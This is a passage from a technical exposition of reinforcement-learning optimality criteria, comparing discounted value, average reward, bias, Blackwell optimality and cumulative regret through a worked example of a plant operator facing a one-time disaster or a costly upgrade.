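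In *Death and Discounting*, Shwartz concludes that a sum of discounted costs, each with its own discount factor, generally represents partial information rather than processes that run on different time scales.

**A hazard that depends on the agent.** The identity fails if the operator's own actions affect the chance of closure. Suppose $\gamma = 0.999$ accounts for outside events, and a shortcut adds 5 to the reward at each step but carries a 1% risk of closing the plant. If we leave this risk out of the calculation, constant use of the shortcut is worth 6,000 and careful operation is worth 1,000.

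Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constant discount factor with one that depends on the state and action. They multiply the current reward by $\alpha(s,a)$, the probability that the process continues, and use $\gamma\,\alpha(s,a)$ as the discount factor for that step. For the shortcut, this gives $0.99 \times 6/(1 - 0.999 \times 0.99)$, or about 540. Careful operation is still worth 1,000, so it now ranks above the shortcut.

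They also use their continuation probability to penalize violations of operating limits that aren't physical failures, such as excessive torque in a simulated body with 90 muscles. The probability falls exponentially with the size of the violation. This method barely distinguishes between very large losses, because once a violation has made continuation almost impossible, one a hundred times larger can hardly reduce the probability further. Milosevic and colleagues show that even in a model with two states and two actions, the survival score can stay fixed while the expected total cost grows without limit.

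The zero point of the rewards also starts to matter. With a fixed outside hazard, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, $2/(1-\gamma)$. But if the operator can close the plant and receive zero from then on, the same subtraction makes closure attractive, because normal running now earns −1 per step while closure still earns zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) similarly proves that AIμ, a theoretical ideal agent that knows how its environment works, seeks death if its rewards lie between −1 and 0 and death counts as zero.

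Some discount factors can't be interpreted as survival probabilities because they exceed 1. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a decision-theoretic justification for such factors and for letting them depend on the state and action.

### When do discounted and average values agree?

Multiplying a discounted value by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1. The disaster lowers this average by

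$$(1-\gamma)\cdot 100\,\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} = 100\,\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{10}),$$

which tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For an immediate disaster, the reduction is 9.6 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, about 1 when it is 0.999 and 0.001 when it is 0.999999. A permanent ruin lowers the average by $\gamma^t$, which tends to 1 whatever its date. The scaled value therefore agrees with the gain in the limit. Without the scaling, the cost of the disaster rises toward its full 1,000. The loss disappears only by comparison with a future whose total weight grows without bound.

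Hutter studies a different limit. He keeps the discount weights fixed and looks at the future from later and later steps. His weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ can be any positive sequence that never increases and has a finite sum. From step $k$, the discounted value is

$$V_k = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i, \qquad \Gamma_k = \sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i.$$

Because the weights belong to fixed dates, the agent is always time-consistent. The ratio $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ generalizes the effective horizon. It is $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every age for geometric weights and $k+1$ for the quadratic weights $1/(k(k+1))$, so under the quadratic weights the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

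Hutter proves that if $V_k$ and the average reward both converge, their limits are equal, for any bounded rewards and any such weights. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, convergence of the average implies convergence of $V_k$. If it grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of $V_k$ implies convergence of the average. Quadratic weights satisfy both conditions.

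Geometric weights satisfy only the second condition. Suppose the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for three, 0 for four and so on. The average reward tends to one half. But a geometric discounter's horizon stays the same while the runs lengthen, so $V_k$ comes close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s.

Under the theorem, a discounting operator still gives weight to a disaster ahead. For a one-time disaster, $V_k$ equals 1 at every step after the repairs because the loss is then in the past. This agrees with the average, which also tends to 1. Before the disaster, $V_k$ includes the loss, unlike the limit.

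Hutter recommends quadratic discounting because it needs no preset time scale. Its effect on the upgrade is unusual. Counting steps from 1, an upgrade at step $k$ changes the discounted total by

$$\frac{0.01k-1{,}000}{k(k+10)}.$$

This is negative before step 100,000 and largest near step 200,000. The operator plans from the first step to upgrade around step 200,000 and keeps to that plan.

### What happens when discounted values are averaged over time?

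Even with a fixed discount factor, a different kind of averaging removes its influence. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the long-run share of steps that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $J$ be its discounted value averaged with these shares. The value of each state is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging over states turns the immediate rewards into the gain $g^\pi$. The next states occur in the same long-run shares, so their average value is again $J$. Hence $J = g^\pi + \gamma J$, and

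$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g^\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

For example, suppose the plant has a disaster every 2,000 steps, which gives it a gain of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted value is about −856 when a disaster begins and almost 100 just after repairs, but the average over the whole cycle is 50. For any discount factor, this average is the gain divided by $1-\gamma$, so ranking policies by it is the same as ranking them by gain.

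Dewanto and Gallagher trace the identity to Singh and colleagues (1994) and note that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto also prove it in their reinforcement learning textbook. Sutton and Barto conclude that the discount factor is part of the solution method, not the problem's definition. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues, including Sutton, build on this to argue against discounting in continuing tasks, which are never divided into separate episodes.

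The argument concerns agents that use function approximation. When a task has too many states to list in a table, the agent must choose from a limited family of policies, such as those a neural network can represent. A full table can always represent a policy that has the highest discounted value from every state, but a limited family may not contain one. One policy may be better from some states and worse from others, so the best policy is undefined until someone decides how much weight to give each state.

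Naik and colleagues consider several ways to decide. Weighting states by how often the policy visits them leads back to the gain through the identity. Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 also leads to the gain. Weighting only the starting states keeps the influence of $\gamma$, but they reject this because it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless life and to states the agent may never see again. They recommend maximizing average reward directly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection that discounted solutions depend on where the agent starts.

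Ordinary discounting algorithms usually pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state instead of maximizing the long-run average of those values, so the identity does not show that they maximize the gain. Naik and colleagues give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 immediately and another brings 2 after five steps. The agent takes the first action if the discount factor $\gamma$ is low and the second if it is high, so its behavior still depends on $\gamma$.

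The paper's title claims more than its argument establishes. Expected discounted value from the starting states is a single number for each policy, so it can rank any family of policies, and Dewanto and Gallagher list it as the objective of a standard class of learning algorithms. The disagreement is about whether the start deserves weight, which determines how much a one-time disaster there counts. Suppose one operator has the disaster at the first step and is careful ever after, while another is careful throughout. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their discounted values from the plant's starting state differ by 956. Averaging discounted values across states, weighted by the long-run share of steps spent in each, gives both operators 100, because the share of steps the first operator spends on repairs shrinks to zero.

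## Which criteria notice a finite loss without discounting it?

The bias includes a finite loss in full. A careful operator collects the gain of 1 at every step, so the bias is 0. An operator who has the disaster once and is careful afterwards falls short of that gain by 100 at each of ten steps, so the bias is −1,000. Moving the disaster from the first step to the millionth doesn't change the ten shortfalls, so the bias is still −1,000.

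The table compares seven plans that start from normal running. Each is a stationary policy if the state includes a step counter. The last column comes from an expansion described below.

| Plan | Gain | Bias | Next coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disaster at step 0, then careful | 1 | −1,000 | 5,500 |
| Disaster at step 100, then careful | 1 | −1,000 | 105,500 |
| Costly upgrade at step 0 | 1.01 | −1,000.1 | 5,501 |
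| Costly upgrade at step 100 | 1.01 | −1,001.1 | 105,561 |
| Permanent ruin at step 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent ruin at step 100 | 0 | 100 | −5,050 |

The plan that ends in ruin at step 100 has a higher bias than careful operation, because it collects 100 good rewards before settling to a gain of 0. It is therefore useful to compare biases only between policies with equal gain. Yu and Heidt call a policy bias optimal if it is gain optimal and no stationary gain-optimal policy has a higher bias from any state. When no upgrade is available, the careful operator's policy is bias optimal, and the policy of the operator who has the disaster is not.

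Unlike the gain, the bias also determines when to upgrade. Each step of waiting lowers the bias by 0.01, so a bias-optimal operator upgrades immediately.

### The expansion, one coefficient at a time

Gain and bias are the first two coefficients of a longer series. It is neatest in terms of the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

$$\gamma V^\pi_\gamma(s) = \frac{g^\pi(s)}{\rho} + h^\pi(s) + \rho\, y_1^\pi(s) + \rho^2 y_2^\pi(s) + \dots$$

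Boone and Tuynman (2026), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe gain optimality as "often too asymptotic" and refine it with the later coefficients. The coefficient $y_1$ is the negative of the sum of the biases of the states the policy passes through, and each later coefficient is computed from the one before it in the same way. If the disaster is immediate, the biases during it are −1,000, −900 and so on up to −100, so $y_1$ is 5,500. If the disaster is 100 steps away, the bias of −1,000 counts 100 more times, so $y_1$ is 105,500.

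So the date of the loss affects the next coefficient, $y_1$, but not the bias. Suppose the law requires one overhaul, either now or in 100 steps, that loses as much reward as the disaster. The two plans have the same gain and bias, but the later overhaul has the higher $y_1$.

In 1969 Arthur Veinott built a ladder of criteria on this series. A policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal, for $n = -1, 0, 1, \dots$, if for every other policy $\pi$ and every starting state

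$$\liminf_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)^{-n}\left(V^{\pi^*}_\gamma(s) - V^{\pi}_\gamma(s)\right) \ge 0.$$

With $n=-1$, the factor $1-\gamma$ shrinks every finite difference to zero as $\gamma \to 1$, so only the gain matters. With $n=0$, the difference is not rescaled, which gives bias optimality. With $n=1$, the formula magnifies differences that vanish in the limit, so it can separate the two overhaul dates.

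Zurek and Chen call a policy bias optimal if its shortfall from the best discounted value vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the shortfall grows without bound, the policy's gain is too low. The shortfall of the operator who has the disaster settles at 1,000, so the gain is optimal but the bias is not. The early overhaul's shortfall shrinks to zero but stays positive for every $\gamma$ below 1, which makes it bias optimal but not 1-discount optimal.

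In *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) recall Veinott's result that in a model with $N$ states, a policy that is optimal up to order $N-2$ is optimal at every order. They prove that an order of roughly $\sqrt{N\log W}$ is enough for models without randomness whose rewards are whole numbers of size at most $W$.

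### Gain first, always

These criteria are lexicographic, which means that they compare policies one coefficient at a time. They prefer the policy with the higher gain, whatever the biases are. If the gains are equal, they compare the biases, and if those are also equal, they compare $y_1$, and so on. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, restate Veinott's theorem that $n$-discount optimality is exactly this ordering, cut off after the coefficient of order $n$.

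The ordering follows from letting $\rho$ go to zero. Compared with declining, the costly upgrade adds $0.01/\rho$ through the gain and subtracts 1,000.1 through the bias. The bias term is larger when $\rho$ is 0.001. Once $\rho$ falls below about 0.00001, the gain term is larger, and it keeps growing as $\rho$ shrinks while the bias term stays constant. A bias difference of a trillion would only lower the value of $\rho$ at which the two terms are equal.

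An agent that follows the whole ladder therefore avoids the pointless disaster but still accepts the upgrade despite its one-time loss. Like an agent that maximizes only gain, it will accept any finite loss for a better long-run average, because it uses bias only to break ties between policies with equal gain. To limit the loss it will accept, an agent needs a criterion that trades bias against gain, such as discounted reward with a fixed discount factor.

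Designers sometimes want this strict priority. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for tasks in which a policy should first succeed as often as possible and then finish quickly. For discount factors close enough to 1, the optimal policy is the shortest among those with the highest success rate. With a lower discount factor, a shorter policy that succeeds less often may be optimal.

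### Blackwell optimality and its discount factor

A policy that is optimal at every order of the ladder is Blackwell optimal, meaning it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. The discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the values of two policies either coincide or cross finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a last crossing, after which their ranking never changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes this by dividing the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

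The original plant has one segment, because careful operation is best for every $\gamma$. With the upgrade on offer there are two, and the boundary is the threshold of about 0.99999 above which the operator accepts. Its exact value is

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{bw}} = 1.0001^{-1/10} \approx 0.9999900005,$$

an effective horizon of about 100,005 steps. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this number the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal and gain optimal.

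The word "every" makes this stricter than Blackwell's original definition, which requires only that one particular policy stay optimal from some point on. Suppose an agent can refuse an offer and receive nothing, or accept it and receive 9, −24 and 16 at successive steps and nothing afterwards. Accepting is worth $9 - 24\gamma + 16\gamma^2 = (3-4\gamma)^2$, which is never negative, so accepting is optimal for every discount factor. But at $\gamma = 3/4$ refusing is equally good, so solving the problem at exactly that value might give the wrong policy. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

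Solving an ordinary discounted problem with $\gamma$ above the Blackwell discount factor yields a Blackwell optimal policy, so it is enough to know an upper bound on that factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik proved one that depends only on the size of the numbers describing the model and assumes nothing about which states can reach which. The bound has to depend on the precision of those numbers, because if the upgrade added $\delta$ per step instead of 0.01, the threshold would be $(1+\delta/100)^{-1/10}$, which approaches 1 as $\delta$ approaches 0.

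Allamigeon and colleagues have since tightened the bound. For $N$ states, whole-number rewards of size at most $W$ and transition probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$, they prove that the threshold interest rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{4WM^{N-1}\binom{N+1}{\lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor}}.$$

The plant with the upgrade has 11 states and no randomness. Multiplying its rewards by 100 makes them whole numbers of size at most 9,900. The formula then guarantees that an effective horizon of about 37 million steps is long enough, though only about 100,005 are needed. The 2025 bound by Gaubert and colleagues for models without randomness gives about 168 billion steps.

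Some models require enormous horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent can collect 0 or a positive reward at each step, and taking the reward may start a chain of unlikely events that ends in a permanent loss. Suppose the reward is 1, the loss is 1 per step, and the chain has ten events in a row that each have probability 1/10. Then one attempt in ten billion leads straight to the loss. An agent that keeps taking the reward ends up with a gain of −1, but discounting favors taking it unless the effective horizon exceeds about ten billion steps.

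Such a discount factor takes few digits to write down, and Grand-Clément and Petrik derive polynomial-time algorithms for MDPs from their bound. The bound is much less useful for methods whose running time grows with the effective horizon.

### Overtaking, and the axioms behind it

The overtaking criterion also compares running totals, without a discount factor. A policy is overtaking optimal if, for every rival and any margin, however small, its expected total reward eventually never trails the rival's by more than that margin. After the other operator's repairs, the careful operator's total stays 1,000 ahead. The operator who accepts the upgrade draws level after 100,010 steps and leads from then on. The overtaking criterion therefore ranks both of these operators above their rivals, as Blackwell optimality does.

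An overtaking-optimal policy may not exist. Suppose a machine alternately pays 2 and 0, and its operator can start it now or first take a payment of $c$ and start it one step later. The immediate start is ahead by $2-c$ after an odd number of steps and behind by $c$ after an even number, so if $c$ is between 0 and 2, neither choice stays ahead. Average overtaking averages the immediate start's lead over time, which gives $1-c$, so starting now is better when $c$ is below 1. Yu and Heidt note that average overtaking, 0-discount optimality and bias optimality are equivalent.

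Three axioms are enough to single out average overtaking as a ranking of the reward streams that stationary policies produce in a finite MDP:

- **Monotonicity.** A stream that is at least as good at every step and better at some step is better.
- **Independence of the zero point.** Adding the same sequence of amounts to two streams does not change their ranking.
- **Compensation.** Delaying a stream by one step and filling the gap with its average reward gives an equally good stream.

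Average reward satisfies the last two axioms but violates monotonicity, because improving a single reward doesn't change the average. Discounting violates compensation. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, delaying the plant's immediate disaster by one step and receiving the normal reward of 1 in that step reduces the discounted loss from 956 to about 947. Under the compensation axiom, the delay makes no difference, so the date of the disaster doesn't matter.

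To prove this for two streams $u$ and $v$ with equal averages, let $\sigma$ be the sequence of leads of $u$ over $v$, and $\bar\sigma$ its average. Each difference $u_t - v_t$ is the change in the lead, so $u - v = \sigma - (0,\sigma)$, where $(0,\sigma)$ is $\sigma$ delayed by one step with a 0 in front. By independence of the zero point, $u$ and $v$ rank the same way as $\sigma$ and $(0,\sigma)$. By compensation, $\sigma$ is as good as $(\bar\sigma, \sigma)$, which differs from $(0,\sigma)$ only in the first entry. By monotonicity, then, $u$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when $\bar\sigma \ge 0$. The careful operator's leads over the one who has an immediate disaster are 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, where they stay, so their average is 1,000.

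The axioms also imply that gain takes priority over bias. Suppose we cut every reward in the upgrade stream after the first million steps by 0.01, so that its average falls to 1. Its cumulative lead over declining then settles at about 9,000, so it ranks above declining under the equal-average case. By monotonicity, the uncut stream is better than the cut one, so it also ranks above declining. The same argument works for a larger initial loss if the cut starts later. Anyone who rejects such a trade must either give up one of the three axioms or stop ranking policies by expected rewards alone.

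### Where the criteria come apart

With infinitely many states, Blackwell optimality no longer guarantees the best average. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives an example with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards in which a policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1 but not for the long-run average. The paper also gives conditions that rule this out.

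Hutter's stream of 1s and 0s, whose average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, shows how discounted and average-reward criteria can conflict. Discounting weights the stream more smoothly, and its discounted value multiplied by $1-\gamma$ stays between 0.49 and 0.51 once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. If an agent must choose between this stream and a steady reward of 0.45, the stream has the higher discounted value for every discount factor near 1, but the steady reward ranks higher under a criterion that scores a swinging average by its lowest recurring level, here about one third.

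*Robust* MDPs, which allow a set of possible transition probabilities and evaluate each policy under the worst of them, may have no Blackwell optimal policy. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so neither action stays optimal.

### Finding a policy in practice

An engineer who doesn't know the model has no reliable way to choose a high enough discount factor. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward $\epsilon$ per step or walk $H$ steps without reward to a place that pays 1 per step. It stays whenever $\epsilon > \gamma^H$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the agent walks only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9954. Denis proves that knowing both rewards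 and the distance is enough to choose a suitable discount factor in problems of this kind. Knowing only two of these three quantities is not enough, because for any discount factor the engineer picks, some problem consistent with the two known quantities requires a higher one.

Even a correct discount factor may not help an algorithm that finds only approximately optimal policies. Just above the Blackwell discount factor, a policy with the wrong gain has almost the same discounted value as the best policy. With an effective horizon of 101,000 steps, accepting the plant's upgrade beats declining it by about 10, out of a total of about 101,000. An algorithm that guarantees a value within 0.1% of the best could return either policy. Denis observed the same problem in a small experiment with delayed Q-learning, which guarantees only approximate optimality. With $\gamma$ less than $10^{-10}$ above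 the threshold of about 0.847, all five runs learned a policy that takes the small nearby reward, after about 26 billion samples each. With $\gamma = 0.85$ and a looser error tolerance, all five found the Blackwell optimal policy but needed about 100 billion samples.

Dewanto and Gallagher tried to avoid choosing a discount factor. Their 2021 method gradually adjusts a randomized policy to raise its gain, then switches to raising its bias once the gain seems to have stopped improving. A penalty that grows steeply near the edge of the gain-optimal region keeps the second stage from reducing the gain. The resulting policy is at best bias optimal, which they call nearly Blackwell optimal. They also assume that every policy settles into a single set of recurrent states. The plant with its one-way upgrade breaks this assumption, because under a policy that declines the upgrade, the old plant and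 the rebuilt plant would each run forever.

### Can a learner tell that a disaster is pointless?

Suppose that rebuilding the plant changes its reward per step by an unknown amount $\theta$, and that the operator can convert the plant back at the same loss of 1,000. A bias-optimal operator rebuilds if $\theta$ is positive, however small, but leaves the plant as it is if $\theta$ is exactly zero, because rebuilding would then lose 1,000 and gain nothing. A learner that estimates $\theta$ from noisy rewards can eventually detect a difference of 0.01, but no finite amount of data can establish that the difference is exactly zero.

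Boone and Tuynman turn this difficulty into a general theorem about communicating MDPs. It rests on the Bellman equation for average reward,

$$g^* + h(s) = \max_a\left\{r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\right\}.$$

A policy is Bellman optimal if its own gain and bias satisfy this equation. According to Boone and Maillard, every bias-optimal policy is Bellman optimal and every Bellman-optimal policy is gain optimal, but neither converse holds. When $\theta$ is zero, one Bellman-optimal policy leaves the plant alone in either form. Another always converts a rebuilt plant back to the old form, losing 1,000 for no benefit. This second policy satisfies the equation because its own bias already includes the loss from the conversion, so staying rebuilt for one more step only postpones that loss and has the same value as converting now.

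The theorem concerns algorithms whose chance of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero. Such an algorithm can stop in finite time, at any required confidence level, if and only if the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. The same condition applies whether the algorithm seeks a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell optimal policy. *Identification of Blackwell Optimal Policies for Deterministic MDPs* (Boone and Gaujal, 2023) had earlier characterized which models with deterministic transitions permit identification.

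The proof relies on small changes to the model. If two Bellman-optimal policies exist, an arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transition probabilities can make either one the only gain-optimal policy. A learner that stopped after finitely many observations would very probably make the same recommendation in both altered models, and that recommendation would be wrong in at least one.

A learner can still arrive at the right policy without being able to certify it. It can't simply trust its estimates, because chance errors keep breaking ties one way or the other. In an example from Boone and Tuynman, two positions both pay 2 per step, but the learner's estimates are 2.1 and 1.96. Their algorithm, HOPE, treats differences below a tolerance of $t^{-1/4}$ at step $t$ as ties and chooses between tied options by their bias. Estimation errors shrink faster than this tolerance, so HOPE eventually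 recognizes both true ties and true differences, with a probability of error that tends to zero. This can take very long when the differences are small. On a scale where the plant's rewards lie between 0 and about 1, the upgrade's extra 0.01 becomes 0.0001, and the tolerance does not fall below that until step $10^{16}$.

The original plant is an easy case. During normal running, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 1 for care and −999 for carelessness, so careful operation is the only Bellman-optimal policy. Boone and Tuynman give a rule for stopping HOPE that depends on this gap, the range of the biases and the time needed to return to normal running. With a 5% chance of error allowed, the rule stops the algorithm after roughly 350,000 trials of the careless action, each of which causes the disaster. The number is high partly because the rule has to work for every communicating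 model, and partly because HOPE chooses actions at random throughout, regardless of the losses they cause. The theorem does not extend to a plant where carelessness might cause permanent ruin, because a learner there could not repeat the trial.

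## What does cumulative regret record of a single disaster?

A careful operator of the original plant has zero regret at every date, because the plant's optimal gain is 1 and the operator earns 1 per step. If the disaster begins at step 0, regret rises by 100 at each of the ten bad steps, reaches 1,000 and stays there. A disaster at step one million adds the same 1,000. Cumulative regret therefore includes the loss, which does not affect the gain, and, unlike discounted value, gives it the same weight whenever it happens. For any stationary policy with optimal gain, expected regret converges to the negative of the policy's bias.

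Learning theorists, however, mostly study how fast regret grows, and a single disaster adds only a constant. A learner whose regret is $\sqrt{T}$ and another whose regret is $\sqrt{T} + 1{,}000$ have the same growth rate. Regret per step is the shortfall in average reward, and the disaster's contribution to it tends to zero.

Cumulative regret, even when known exactly, does not show how the loss was spread over time. A regret of 1,000 can come from one disaster or from a plant that earns 0.999 instead of 1 per step for a million steps. Random variation in the rewards can also hide the disaster. If each reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the total after a million steps has a standard deviation of 1,000, which is as large as the loss from the disaster.

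### Charging the loss to the action that caused it

To get rid of this noise, researchers often replace the observed rewards with a charge for each action. The charge is the Bellman gap, the amount by which an action falls short in the Bellman equation:

$$\Delta^*(s,a) = g^* + h^*(s) - r(s,a) - \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h^*(s').$$

Here $h^*$ is the bias of a bias-optimal policy. In the original plant it is 0 during normal running and −100 for each repair step still to come. A careless action brings a reward of −99 and leaves nine repair steps, so its gap is

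$$1 + 0 - (-99) - (-900) = 1{,}000.$$

Careful operation and every repair step have a gap of zero. With three repair steps to go, for example, the gap is $1 - 300 + 99 + 200 = 0$. The whole loss therefore falls on the careless choice.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, derives an exact relation between these charges and regret. If we rearrange the definition of the gap and add it up over time, the bias terms cancel except at the two ends:

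$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta^*(s_t,a_t)\right] - h^*(s_0) + \mathbb{E}[h^*(s_T)].$$

One step into a disaster, the gaps total 1,000 but the operator has lost only 100 so far. The other 900 will be lost during the repairs still to come. Boone and Maillard prove that in a communicating MDP the gap total never differs from expected regret by more than the span of $h^*$, its highest value minus its lowest. In the plant the span is exactly 900. The span also limits the error in the benchmark $Tg^*$. An operator who takes over just after a careless step and makes no mistakes still ends with a regret of 900 from the repairs that step made necessary.

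In the plant with the costly upgrade, the same ten rewards of −99 produce no gap, because the optimal gain there is 1.01 and accepting the upgrade is therefore the optimal action. Each step of declining has a gap of 0.01. If the operator accepts, regret settles at 1,000.1, which comes from the end terms of the formula. If the operator never accepts, regret grows by 0.01 per step and exceeds that of accepting at the break-even time.

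### How many disasters does sublinear regret allow?

Suppose a disaster begins at steps 25, 36, 49 and every later square number. By step $T$ there have been about $\sqrt{T}$ disasters. Regret is roughly $1{,}000\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear, so this operator counts as having learned successfully. By step $10^8$ the plant has had about 10,000 disasters, and the average loss is 0.1 per step. By step $10^{12}$ it has had about a million, and the average loss is 0.001. The disasters never stop, but the gap between them grows from about 20,000 steps at step $10^8$ to about two million at step $10^{12}$.

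| Record | Regret at $10^4$ steps | At $10^6$ steps | At $10^8$ steps | Regret per step at $10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| A disaster at every square from 25 | 95,000 | 995,000 | 9,995,000 | 0.1 |
| A disaster every 2,000 steps | 5,000 | 500,000 | 50 million | 0.5 |
| Permanent ruin at the start | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 1 |

Sublinear growth alone is an even weaker guarantee than this. If about $T/\ln T$ disasters occur by step $T$, regret is still sublinear, but the average loss per step stays above 1 until $T$ reaches about $10^{434}$.

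Permanent ruin reduces reward by only 1 per step, but its regret grows in proportion to $T$. That regret exceeds the regret from the single disaster after 1,000 steps and from the disasters at square numbers after about a million. A 1% chance of ruin at the start gives an expected regret of $0.01T$, which is also linear. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) therefore assumes that the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. Without that assumption, a learner that doesn't know the environment may enter a worse part of it and have linear regret against the policy that was optimal at the start. Some definitions of regret instead use the best reward still available from the agent's current state, which changes how much regret ruin produces. The plant with the costly upgrade meets Dai and Walter's assumption even though it isn't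 communicating, because the old plant can still become the rebuilt one.

A learner can't always reduce the number of disasters to zero, either. Boone and Maillard consider consistent learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ in every model of a given class. In their example, two connected rings of states give noisy rewards, with an average reward of 2 per step on the inner ring and 1 on the outer. In a second model, the inner ring is identical but the outer one has an average reward of 2.1. A learner that stays on the inner ring gets no evidence about which model is true. To do well in both, it must keep returning to the outer ring, and its regret must grow at least like a constant times $\log T$. The constant is determined by the least regret needed to gather enough evidence against every such rival model. Boone gives an algorithm that achieves this minimum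 growth in every communicating model, under mild conditions on the class.

For the plant, the minimum regret is small. Suppose the operator knows the layout of the plant but not its average rewards, and each reward has normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. A rival model in which carelessness earns at least as much as care must raise the ten bad rewards by 100 each on average. Boone and Maillard's formula then gives a minimum regret of about $(\sigma^2/50)\ln T$, or $\sigma^2/50{,}000$ disasters for each unit of $\ln T$. Even with $\sigma = 100$, this comes to about four disasters in the first $10^8$ steps. If each bad reward were only 1 below normal, each trial would lose less, but the operator would need 10,000 times as many trials because smaller differences take more data to detect.

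These necessary trials are separate from the mistakes a learner makes while exploiting what it knows. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) studies tasks repeated in episodes, where the learner explores in some episodes and exploits in the rest. If the best policy is unique, the expected number of exploitation episodes in which the learner uses a worse policy is finite, even over an endless run.

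### What does the UCRL2 guarantee allow?

For a guarantee at a definite time, growth rates are not enough. Jaksch and colleagues give the constants for UCRL2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every starting state and every $T > 1$,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le 34\,D S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)},$$

for diameter $D$, $S$ states and $A$ actions. For rewards in another interval, the right-hand side gains a factor of $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$.

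The plant has ten states, at most two actions in each, a diameter of nine and a reward range of 100. With $\delta = 0.05$, UCRL2's regret bound after $10^{12}$ steps is about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$, or 2.4 per step, which would allow 2.4 billion disasters. Before about step 430 million, the bound exceeds 100 per step and rules nothing out, because even an operator who is always careless loses at most 100 per step. UCRL2 may do far better in this plant, because the bound must hold for every communicating MDP with these dimensions.

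The bound grows with the size of the disaster in two ways. If each bad reward is a thousand times further below normal, the reward range is a thousand times larger. If repairs take twice as long, the diameter roughly doubles. In this plant, range times diameter is 900, just one step's loss short of the disaster's full 1,000. So if we divide the bound by the size of the disaster, the size almost disappears, and what remains is a limit on the number of disasters:

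$$0.9 \times 34\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

If each of the ten bad rewards were 100 billion below normal instead of 100, a disaster would reduce total reward by a trillion. The guarantee would still allow 2.4 billion such disasters in the first $10^{12}$ steps.

A better algorithm can reduce the factors that multiply $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst-case regret, but it cannot remove the $\sqrt{T}$ itself. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, suitably large $S$, $A$ and $D$, and any $T \ge DSA$, some MDP makes the expected regret at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. The slides for *The Sliding Regret* (Boone and Gaujal, 2024) list the algorithms that have come closer to this bound since UCRL2. Two of them, EBF from 2019 and PM-EVI from 2024, reach the order of $\sqrt{DSAT\log T}$, so only the logarithm and the constant separate them from the lower bound. The lower bound is consistent with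 regret that grows like $\log T$ in a fixed MDP, because the hardest MDP may change with $T$. UCRL2's expected regret in a fixed MDP is logarithmic, with a factor of $D^2$ and a factor that grows as the second-best policy's gain approaches the best.

The guarantee weakens further if the environment can change. To handle up to $\ell - 1$ changes, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 at steps close to $i^3/\ell^2$ for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and their regret bound then grows like $T^{2/3}$. With one possible change and a billion steps, the learner restarts almost 1,600 times, each time discarding whatever it had learned about carelessness.

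### Counting the reward lost in recovery

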